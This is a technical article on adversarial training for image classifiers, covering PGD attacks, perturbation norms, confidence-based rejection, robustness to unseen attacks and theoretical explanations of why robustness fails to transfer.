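# Adversarial training against unseen attacks, and what rejecting low-confidence inputs adds

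## Threat models, adversarial training and rejection by confidence

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. During training, a search algorithm looks for the most damaging change to each image, and the network learns to give the altered image its correct label. The resulting resistance covers changes of the kind and size that the algorithm searched over, but tends to vanish against others. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT), Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) instead proposed training the network to give the altered images low confidence, then rejecting every input whose confidence falls below a threshold. They wanted the classifier to handle attacks it never trained on by declining to answer.

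The usual illustration of the underlying weakness is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed it to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, then moved every value in the image up or down by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record on GoogLeNet's input scale. A person can't see the change, but GoogLeNet's answer went from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to the figures reprinted with the picture in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

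Szegedy and colleagues had introduced the name "adversarial examples" for such inputs a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that an image altered to mislead one network often misleads another trained on different data. More than a decade of work has not eliminated the weakness, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

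Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why using a weighted sum. Suppose part of a network adds up $n$ input values, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. Random changes to the inputs mostly cancel out in the total. But moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$, because all the changes push it the same way. For a photograph, $n$ can exceed 100,000.

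### Threat models and norms

A claim of robustness needs a statement of what the attacker may do, called the threat model. Without limits, an attacker could replace the panda with a real gibbon and always get the label "gibbon". In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) include the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in the threat model, and recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Stutz and colleagues use the term only for the capabilities, meaning the set of changes that the attacker may make to an input. This set usually contains every change whose size, by some measure of distance, is at most a small number $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget.

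A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, here from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). An attacker changes the image by adding a perturbation, which is a list of the same length. Norms measure the distance between the original and the altered image. For example, an attacker might add the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) to a grey image of four pixels. The table gives the size of this perturbation in four norms, next to the budgets that Stutz and colleagues allowed in their main tests on three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes).

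| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | Budget on MNIST | Budget on SVHN and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | the largest single change | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| L2 | the square root of the summed squares | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| L1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 18 | 24 |
| L0 | how many values change at all | 2 | 15 | 10 |

The norms permit very different images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 0.03, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, gives a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.03, an L2 norm of about 1.66 and an L1 norm of about 92. This is within the L2 budget of 2 but nearly four times the L1 budget. An attacker with an L0 budget of 10 can change ten values from fully dark to fully bright. Each of those changes is more than thirty times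 what the L-infinity budget permits, so training within that budget never includes such an image.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are "highly limited" and do not match real threats well. They defend them as an exercise because a network that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, although robustness to the tiny changes does not guarantee robustness to anything else. They also note that if a defence is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of at most 1.5, a successful L-infinity attack does not disprove the claim, but shows that it may be of limited use in practice.

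### The min-max objective and the attack inside it

Ordinary training looks for network weights, written $\theta$, that make the average loss over the training images small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on an image $x$ with true class $y$. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker into this formula:

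$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the largest loss that any perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ can cause on an image $x$. The expectation averages this loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimum is taken over the model's weights to make that average as small as possible.

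Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so attacks approximate it. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss. For an L-infinity budget, it works as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image values, with the weights held fixed. It gives, for each value, the direction in which a small move raises the loss.
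3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the 0–1 range back into it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the clipping, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

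Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the step size is 0.01. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel reaches 0.53 after three steps. A fourth step takes it to 0.54, and clipping returns it to 0.53. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they used 7 steps of 2 within a budget of 8.

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs less computation than PGD because it takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. Mądry and colleagues found that, with large perturbation budgets, networks trained on single-step attacks learned to handle the images those attacks produced but had no robustness against PGD. To test PGD itself, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached were close together, with no extreme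 outliers, and they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The experiments don't prove that a network is robust, because a failed search doesn't rule out a damaging perturbation.

After PGD perturbs the images, an ordinary training step updates the weights on them, using the original labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the plain loss at the worst-case point. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. In these 2017 experiments, a wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack within the perturbation budget used in training, the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of the images correctly.

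The cross-entropy in this objective approaches zero only as the probability of the true class approaches 1, so training pushes the network to predict "panda" with near certainty on every image within the budget, including those at its edge. The objective has no term for images outside the budget, so the network's outputs on them are a by-product of training on images within it.

### Attacks outside the training set

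An attack is "seen" if its perturbations lie inside the set used in training and "unseen" if they do not. Stutz and colleagues trained on L-infinity perturbations only, and tested on these unseen kinds:

- A larger budget in the same norm: 0.06 where training used 0.03, or 0.4 where it used 0.3.
- Another norm: L2, L1 or L0, with the budgets in the table above.
- Adversarial frames: the attacker may repaint a border of the image at will, 2 pixels wide on MNIST and 3 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but may not touch the middle. A 3-pixel border is about a third of a CIFAR-10 image.
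- Distal adversarial examples: the attacker starts from random noise, not from a photograph, and optimises it until the network assigns it some class with high confidence.
- Corrupted inputs: noise, blur, compression and similar damage, with no attacker involved.

Distal examples are easy to make. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) reproduce a grid of noise images, each moved by one gradient step towards the class "airplane". A network trained on CIFAR-10 classified many of them as airplanes with at least 50% confidence.

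### Confidence and the threshold

A classifier with $K$ classes computes a raw score $g_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$f_k(x) = \frac{e^{g_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{g_j(x)}}$$

With three classes and scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The confidence is the largest probability, 0.84. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the network spreads them over classes such as panda and gibbon even when the image is pure noise. The closest it can come to "none of these" is to give every class the same probability, which for ten classes means a confidence of 0.1.

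A system with a reject option returns the top class when this confidence is at least a fixed threshold $\tau$, and otherwise returns no label. On an ordinary network the threshold offers little protection, because adversarial examples tend to receive high confidence. One of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.25, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits at an average confidence of 97.6%. Training a network of the same kind on single-step attacks cut the error to 17.9%, but the average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. These high-confidence mistakes motivate changing the confidence itself during training.

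Stutz and colleagues set $\tau$ at a 99% true positive rate (99% TPR), meaning that at least 99% of the clean images the network classifies correctly must pass. Misclassified clean images are not counted, since rejecting them loses no correct answers. They found $\tau$ by sorting the network's confidences on 1,000 held-out clean images. If the network classifies 970 of these correctly, at most 9 of the 970 may fall below the threshold, so $\tau$ can be as high as the tenth-lowest confidence among them. Each network has its own $\tau$, which was about 0.6 for CCAT on SVHN.

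The confidence threshold is chosen without using attacked images, for two reasons. First, a high enough threshold rejects nearly every attack along with most legitimate inputs, so two defences are comparable only if both reject the same share of correctly classified clean images. Second, if a defender tuned the threshold on L1 attacks, a good result against them would no longer be evidence about attacks that nobody anticipated. Once the threshold is fixed, the attacker can study it and look for an input that the model misclassifies with confidence above it.

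### Correct, rejected or not fooled

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and someone has altered the panda photograph. If the network outputs "panda" at 0.9, it has classified the attacked image correctly. If it outputs "gibbon" at 0.35, the system rejects the image and the user gets no label. The system also rejects "panda" at 0.4, even though the top class is right. The attacker succeeds only if the network outputs a wrong class with confidence above the threshold, such as "gibbon" at 0.9. Correct answers and rejections therefore both count as "not being fooled", so a system that rejected every image would never be fooled.

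Results on these goals can differ greatly. Stutz and colleagues attacked a CCAT network on SVHN with L-infinity perturbations inside the training budget. Without a confidence threshold, the network misclassified 91.0% of the test images; with the threshold, the error among images able to pass it was 38.5%. For a network trained with standard adversarial training, the figures were 56.9% and 54.9%. The CCAT network was thus far worse at classifying attacked images correctly, but with rejection it was clearly better at not being fooled.

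The value of a rejection depends on the input. A distal example has no correct class, so rejecting it is the only right response. The altered panda is still clearly a panda to a human. Rejecting it is better than labelling it "gibbon", but the attacker has still stopped the system from giving an answer it would otherwise have got right.

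## Measured robustness outside the training budget

Testing a classifier that has no reject option on attacks it never trained on shows how far adversarial training carries over by itself. The simplest test keeps the norm and raises the budget. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* as a baseline for their rejection method. They used PGD in the L-infinity norm to train a small convolutional network on MNIST and 20-layer networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Half of the networks used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on a clean image and on its perturbed copy. They then attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that most researchers use as the standard test.

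| Dataset and budgets | Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy at the training budget | Accuracy at the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 then 0.4 | Standard | 98.8% | 84.7% | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 then 0.4 | TRADES | 99.1% | 89.3% | 0% |
| SVHN, 8/255 then 16/255 | Standard | 92.6% | 45.1% | 11.7% |
| SVHN, 8/255 then 16/255 | TRADES | 92.2% | 52.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 then 16/255 | Standard | 84.8% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
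| CIFAR-10, 8/255 then 16/255 | TRADES | 82.1% | 48.7% | 15.2% |

On CIFAR-10, doubling the attack budget cut the accuracy of standard adversarial training by more than three quarters. On MNIST, raising it by a third fooled the network on all 1,000 digits.

The MNIST attack leaves the digit recoverable at 0.4, but the network has not learned to use the information that remains. Most MNIST pixels are close to black (0) or white (1). A change of 0.4 takes a black pixel to 0.4 at most and a white one to 0.6 at least, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 would recover nearly the whole image.

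*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) treats an attacker as unforeseen if the test threat model contains the whole training threat model plus additional perturbations. Every perturbation available in training is still available in the test, so the worst-case loss can only stay the same or rise. Some fall in accuracy is therefore expected, and the interesting quantity is how much the loss rises.

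A change of norm works differently, because neither set of allowed perturbations has to contain the other. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network is trained at 8/255 in L-infinity and tested with an L2 budget of 0.5. The L2 budget rules out shifting every value by the full 8/255, but it allows a single value to shift by 0.5, about sixteen times the training limit. A network can therefore do better on the unseen norm than on the one it trained on, as many do.

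### From one norm to another

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 20 published networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They attacked each network in all of the norms, though nearly all the networks had been adversarially trained in only one. Several attacks with different search methods, sharing up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest one any of them found for image $x$, the accuracy at any budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images with $d(x) > \epsilon$, so one run gives the accuracy at every budget.

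The table gives the accuracy of ten of these networks at the budgets researchers usually quote. For CIFAR-10, the budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. For ImageNet, they are 4/255, 3 and 40.

| Network | Trained on | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline from a public code library | L-infinity | 51.5% | 58.6% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with images from a diffusion model (2023) | L-infinity | 67.8% | 70.3% | 10.4% |
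| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (2021) | L-infinity | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (2021) | L2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (2023) | L1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (2024) | L0 | 0% | 7.4% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet (2020) | L-infinity | 29.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet, with filtered training data (2024) | L-infinity | 45.3% | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer (2023) | L-infinity | 46.1% | 25.6% | 36.1% |
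| ImageNet, from Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) | L-infinity | 51.3% | 31.3% | 40.7% |

The pool has twelve CIFAR-10 networks trained on L-infinity perturbations. One is a CCAT network, which scored 0% in L-infinity, L2 and L1 because the test did not apply its confidence threshold. The other eleven scored between 51% and 68% in L-infinity and between 58% and 70% in L2, but only 4% to 15% in L1. The network with the highest L1 score, 15.4%, had the lowest L-infinity score of the eleven.

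Much of the good L2 result comes from overlap between the two threat models. An L2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps, well within the 8 that the L-infinity budget allows. An L2 perturbation of this size exceeds the L-infinity budget only if it is concentrated on fewer values. An L1 budget of 12 lets the attacker turn twelve values from fully dark to fully bright. That change has an L2 norm of about 3.5, seven times the L2 budget, and also far exceeds the L-infinity budget.

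The usual ImageNet budgets overlap less than those for CIFAR-10. An L2 perturbation of 3, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel image, changes each value by about 2 brightness steps, which is half the L-infinity budget of 4. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives less than a third of the L-infinity budget. The smaller overlap may partly explain why the 2020 ImageNet network in the table kept 29.7% accuracy in L-infinity but only 1.0% in L2. It can't be the whole explanation, because later networks did far better at the same budgets.

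Transfer between norms also depends on its direction. Of the two ResNet-18 networks from the same research project, one was trained in L-infinity and the other in L2. The L2 network was 13 points less accurate than the L-infinity network in L-infinity, but 39 points more accurate in L1. All four L2-trained networks in the pool kept between 30% and 44% accuracy in L-infinity and between 27% and 44% in L1. The L1-trained network did reasonably well in all three norms. Training on L0 perturbations transferred to almost nothing else, and both networks trained this way scored 0% in L-infinity. Adversarial training can therefore carry over to another norm, but L-infinity training, the most common kind, carries over poorly to changes concentrated on a few values.

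In the CIFAR-10 figures, L-infinity-trained networks with high L-infinity accuracy tend to have high L2 accuracy too. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off, in which raising robustness to one norm typically lowers robustness to the other. The figures show this trade-off when the network stays the same and only the training budget increases.

### Warps, patterns and other distortions

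The experiment with a fixed network comes from Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and trained 48 networks, each against one of eight attacks. Three of the attacks were the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. The fourth, Elastic, warps the image. The other four were new:

- JPEG alters the frequency values in which the JPEG format stores an image.
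- Fog and Snow draw simulated weather over the picture and adjust its details to mislead the network.
- Gabor overlays striped noise and tunes properties such as the direction of the stripes.

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across such different attacks, because a given amount of warping has no obvious equivalent in snowflakes. Kang and colleagues therefore scored a network $M$ against an attack $A$ relative to networks trained on that attack:

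$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the network's accuracy under the attack at size $\epsilon_k$, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy that a standard network reached at that size after training on $A$ itself. If a network averages 30% over the six sizes and the networks trained on $A$ average 60%, its score is 50. The last column of the next table averages the scores for L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor, none of which the networks in the table had trained on.

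| Training | Accuracy, no attack | L-infinity score | L2 score | Mean of six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, about 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

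Training with a modest L-infinity budget tripled the mean score on unseen attacks. As the budget grew from 4/255 to 32/255, the L-infinity score rose by 16 points, but the L2 score fell by 32 and the mean on unseen attacks fell by more than 10. Choosing among these networks by L-infinity score alone would have selected one of the two that transferred worst.

The architecture, data and training procedure were the same in every row, so the training budget caused the decline. Kang and colleagues suggest that networks trained at large budgets fit L-infinity distortions too closely. But accuracy on clean images also fell, from 83.9% to 70.8%, and a network that recognises fewer clean images will usually recognise fewer distorted ones. The scores don't show how much each effect contributed to the decline.

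The attacks could be resisted. For every attack, some network in the study scored above 80, often above 90. The best mean on unseen attacks was much lower, at 50.7, and training on L-infinity and L2 together raised it only to 50.9.

The size of the test attack also matters. One network trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist Elastic attacks at small distortions but failed at larger ones. If the experiment had tested only small distortions, robustness would have appeared to transfer from L2 to Elastic attacks.

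In a later version of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues moved the test to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and replaced the relative score with accuracy. The new test has eight main attacks, and a defender may not train on any of them. The attacker can compute gradients through the defended network. The researchers also ran a study to check that people could still recognise the distorted images. The ordinary ResNet-50 below had no adversarial training, and neither did DINOv2, a large vision transformer pre-trained on a huge collection of unlabelled photographs.

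| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | ResNet-50, L2 5 | ViT-base, L-infinity 4/255 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 76.8% | 86.1% |
| JPEG | 0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 52.6% | 14.3% |
| Elastic (warping) | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 26.3% | 42.6% |
| Wood (overlaid rings) | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 47.2% | 39.7% |
| Glitch (shifted colour bands) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.7% |
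| Kaleidoscope (overlaid polygons) | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% | 46.2% |
| Pixel (coarse blocks) | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 11.9% | 17.2% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 27.1% | 14.2% |
| Gabor (striped noise) | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 19.5% | 29.9% |
| Mean of the eight | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 25.8% | 27.7% |

L-infinity training helped the ResNet-50 against every attack, but only slightly against Kaleidoscope and Gabor. Even against Wood, where it helped most, the network classified fewer than one in four images correctly.

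Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, as the 2019 version did. In these figures its advantage comes entirely from JPEG, where the L2 network scored 39.7% and the L-infinity network 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L2 network averaged 10.2% and the L-infinity network 10.4%. L2 training thus seems to help with attacks that resemble L2 perturbations, but there is little sign here of broader protection.

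### Corrupted inputs

Snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression also degrade images when nobody is attacking. The attacks above are worst-case versions of these distortions and are much more harmful. Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their distortions had little effect on classifiers, and that light snowfall with optimised flakes caused more errors than heavy random snowfall.

Adversarial training helped more against the worst-case versions of some kinds of damage than others. L-infinity training raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.1% to 15.6% on snow and from 0.3% to 5.2% on pixelation. L2 training raised accuracy on pixelation to 9.7%. In the 2019 experiments, L2 training substantially improved the scores on every attack except fog.

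Robustness to fog improved more with AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of simple image alterations, without an attacker. It raised a ResNet-50's score from 15.8 to 28.6 on fog and from 11.9 to 24.7 on snow, but left its JPEG score at 1.8. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly from 94.2% to 95.1%. The mean over the six unseen attacks rose from 13.2 to 23.2, less than half of what L2 adversarial training achieved.

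Adversarial training lowers accuracy mainly on images with little or no damage. The L-infinity ResNet-50 classified 54.5% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Mild random snow would have to lower the ordinary network's accuracy by more than 20 points before the two were equally accurate. The ordinary network could therefore be the better choice for a camera exposed to bad weather but not to attacks.

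### Newer networks and stronger attacks

Extra training data has raised robustness on CIFAR-10 but has not closed the gap between norms. The baseline network that Scionis and colleagues tested scored 51.5% against L-infinity attacks and 4.7% against L1 attacks. The 2023 network, trained with images generated by a diffusion model, scored 67.8% and 10.4%, which widened the gap from 47 to 57 points.

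On ImageNet the gap has narrowed greatly. The three networks from Singh, Croce and Hein kept between 27% and 31% accuracy in L2 and between 35% and 41% in L1, while two networks from 2020 kept at most 2% in L2 and 3% in L1. But a recent network can still have a large gap. The 2024 network trained on filtered data and the 2023 vision transformer had similar accuracy in L-infinity, at 45.3% and 46.1%, yet the transformer's accuracy was five times as high in L2 and more than four times as high in L1.

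Newer architectures also did better in the tests with warps and patterns. Over the eight attacks, the adversarially trained ViT-base averaged 25.8%, ConvNeXt-base, a modern convolutional network, averaged 22.3%, and the ResNet-50 averaged 10.0%. But both newer networks had trained at 4/255 and the ResNet-50 at 8/255, and the 2019 experiments showed that a larger L-infinity budget can itself reduce transfer. Published networks usually differ in architecture, data, training time and budget, so testing them can show that a network fails on an attack but not which of these differences is responsible.

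Pre-training can help without any adversarial training. DINOv2 had the highest average of the networks in the table, largely because it got 46.2% of the Kaleidoscope images right. ConvNeXt-V2-large, pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, averaged 19.2% over the eight attacks even though L-infinity perturbations of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. More data doesn't always help this much. In the 2019 study, training on about a billion images raised one network's mean score only from 13.4 to 19.0.

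Much of this variation doesn't appear on leaderboards. RobustBench, the best-known one, ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at a single budget, and covers only L-infinity and L2. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. The network that came first in L-infinity over the whole range of budgets was 16th in L2, 14th in L1 and 13th in L0.

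Stronger attacks have also lowered some of the transfer figures. Scionis and colleagues' combination of attacks left accuracy on average 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack did in L2, and 0.6 points lower in L1, on the 13 networks they had not used to design it. AutoAttack was slightly stronger in L-infinity. The largest drop was for an ImageNet network trained in L-infinity, whose measured L2 accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5% while its L-infinity accuracy hardly changed.

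## Theoretical explanations for the failure

Networks trained on L-infinity attacks often lose nearly all their accuracy against unseen attacks, but many stay above 50% accuracy against L2 attacks. A good explanation has to account for both results. Researchers have looked for explanations in the shapes of the threat models, in conflicts between the features that resist different attacks, and in the training objective. Learning theorists have also tried to bound how much an unseen attack can raise the loss.

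### The cube and the ball

A perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is a point in 3,072-dimensional space, with one dimension for each colour value. An L-infinity budget of 0.03 allows every point in a cube centred on the origin. The centre of each face lies 0.03 from the origin, while each corner lies 0.03 × √3,072 ≈ 1.66 away in L2 distance. An L2 ball with a radius above 0.03 therefore extends beyond the faces, even though the corners are much farther away.

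The table compares this cube with the other budgets that Stutz and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

| Attack budget | Largest budget in this norm that fits inside the cube | Size of a cube corner in this norm | An allowed change outside the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 2 | 0.03 | 1.66 | four values by 1.0 |
| L1, 24 | 0.03 | 92.2 | 24 values by 1.0 |
| L0, 10 | 0 | 3,072 | ten values by 1.0 |

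A value can change by 1.0 only if it starts fully dark or fully bright. On a uniform mid-grey image, no value can move by more than 0.5, so an attacker must change at least 16 values to reach an L2 size of 2.

The L2 ball of radius 2 contains the whole cube, because the cube's corners are 1.66 from the center. The L2 attacker can therefore make every change the network trained on, and many more. The cube fills less than $10^{-1200}$ of the ball's volume, and even a random perturbation of L2 size 2 changes about 40% of the values by more than 0.03.

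Robustness on the cube therefore guarantees robustness to L2 and L1 changes only up to 0.03, and guarantees none to L0 attacks. Two simple classifiers show how much robustness can vary beyond that guarantee. Each computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 input values and changes its answer if the sum falls by 0.04.

- The first puts a weight of 1 on a single value and ignores the rest. An L-infinity attack of 0.03 lowers the sum by 0.03, which is too little. Lowering that one value by 0.04 succeeds, and this change fits easily within the L2, L1 and L0 budgets.
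- The second puts a weight of 1/3,072 on every value. An L-infinity attack again lowers the sum by 0.03. The best L2 attack of size 2 lowers it by 2/√3,072 ≈ 0.036, the best L1 attack of size 24 by 0.008, and changing ten values by 0.003. All of them fail.

Both classifiers are equally robust on the cube, but the first fails against all three unseen attacks while the second resists them. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives the general rule for classifiers that are linear around an image. The size of the smallest successful perturbation equals the classifier's lead over the rival class divided by a norm of the weights. This norm is the sum of the absolute weights for L-infinity attacks, the square root of the summed squared weights for L2 attacks, and the largest absolute weight for L1 attacks. L-infinity training therefore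 favours a small sum of absolute weights, but it doesn't stop the classifier from relying heavily on a few input values.

Trained networks fall between the two examples. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 48.1% within that budget and 59.8% at an L2 budget of 0.5, which is about sixteen times the L2 radius that robustness within the cube guarantees. At an L1 budget of 12, its accuracy was only 7.7%. For at least 40% of the images, the L1 attack therefore succeeded where the L-infinity attacks had failed. If the L-infinity attacks were thorough, the successful L1 perturbations must have changed at least one value by more than 8/255.

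Networks without adversarial training fail for a different reason, which is that L1 attacks can fool them even while staying close to the L-infinity ball. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited how far an L1 attack could move any single value and reran the attack under that limit. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success with limits of 32/255 or less. In 11 combinations, they kept at least 95% with a limit of 8/255 or less. These results suggest that the attack in Croce and Hein's 2019 experiments often had less concentrated alternatives, even though none of the successful L1 perturbations it found for normally trained networks lay inside the L-infinity ball. The limit's effect on attacks varied more among adversarially trained networks.

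Geometry can also explain why robustness sometimes carries over to unseen attacks. Suppose a classifier resists both L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 and L1 changes of up to 12. Together, these two sets of changes contain an L2 ball of radius only about 0.22. But if the classifier is linear near the image, its decision boundary there is flat, and a flat boundary that avoids both sets also avoids every weighted average of their members. The classifier then resists L2 changes of up to about 0.61, according to the formula in Croce and Hein's 2019 paper.

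Neural networks are only piecewise linear, but the 2021 experiments supported the prediction. Croce and Hein fine-tuned the ResNet-18 for three passes over the training data, using L-infinity and L1 attacks but no L2 attacks. Its accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 rose from 59.8% to 68.1%. A method that also trained on L2 attacks reached 67.0%.

### Features that resist one norm and fail in another

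A network could also fail because no available feature resists both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this happens in an artificial classification problem. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features that each carry a trace of the label under heavy noise:

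$$x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}.$$

With $d$ = 10,000 and $\alpha$ = 2, each weak feature has a mean of 0.02 or −0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label about 97.7% of the time.

An L-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ = 0.04 can shift every weak feature enough to make the group look like the opposite class, but can barely move the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but would need a budget of 400 to shift all the weak features by 0.04. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists the L-infinity attack, and one that uses only the weak features resists the L1 attack.

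Tramèr and Boneh's theorem rules out any cleverer combination. For every classifier $f$, the average of its error rates under the two attacks satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[R(f; S_\infty) + R(f; S_1)\big] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A classifier that always answers +1 already achieves an average of one half.

The proof compares two attacked inputs. The first has class +1, and the L-infinity attacker reverses its weak features. Its strong feature still points to +1 as often as before, but its weak features now point to −1. The second has class −1, so its weak features already point to −1, and the L1 attacker flips its strong feature so that it points to +1 as often as in the first input. The two inputs follow the same distribution but have different correct labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the signs reversed. The classifier's accuracies under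 these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and stronger attacks can only lower the total.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L-infinity noise combined with small rotations and shifts of the image. The spatial attacker moves the strong feature to one of $N$ positions to hide it among the weak ones. The average error is at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$.

Real images have many more kinds of features than these simple distributions, and Tramèr and Boneh warn that such distributions do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Their CIFAR-10 results contradict the theorem's conclusion for images, at least at the budgets they used (4/255 in L-infinity and about 7.8 in L1).

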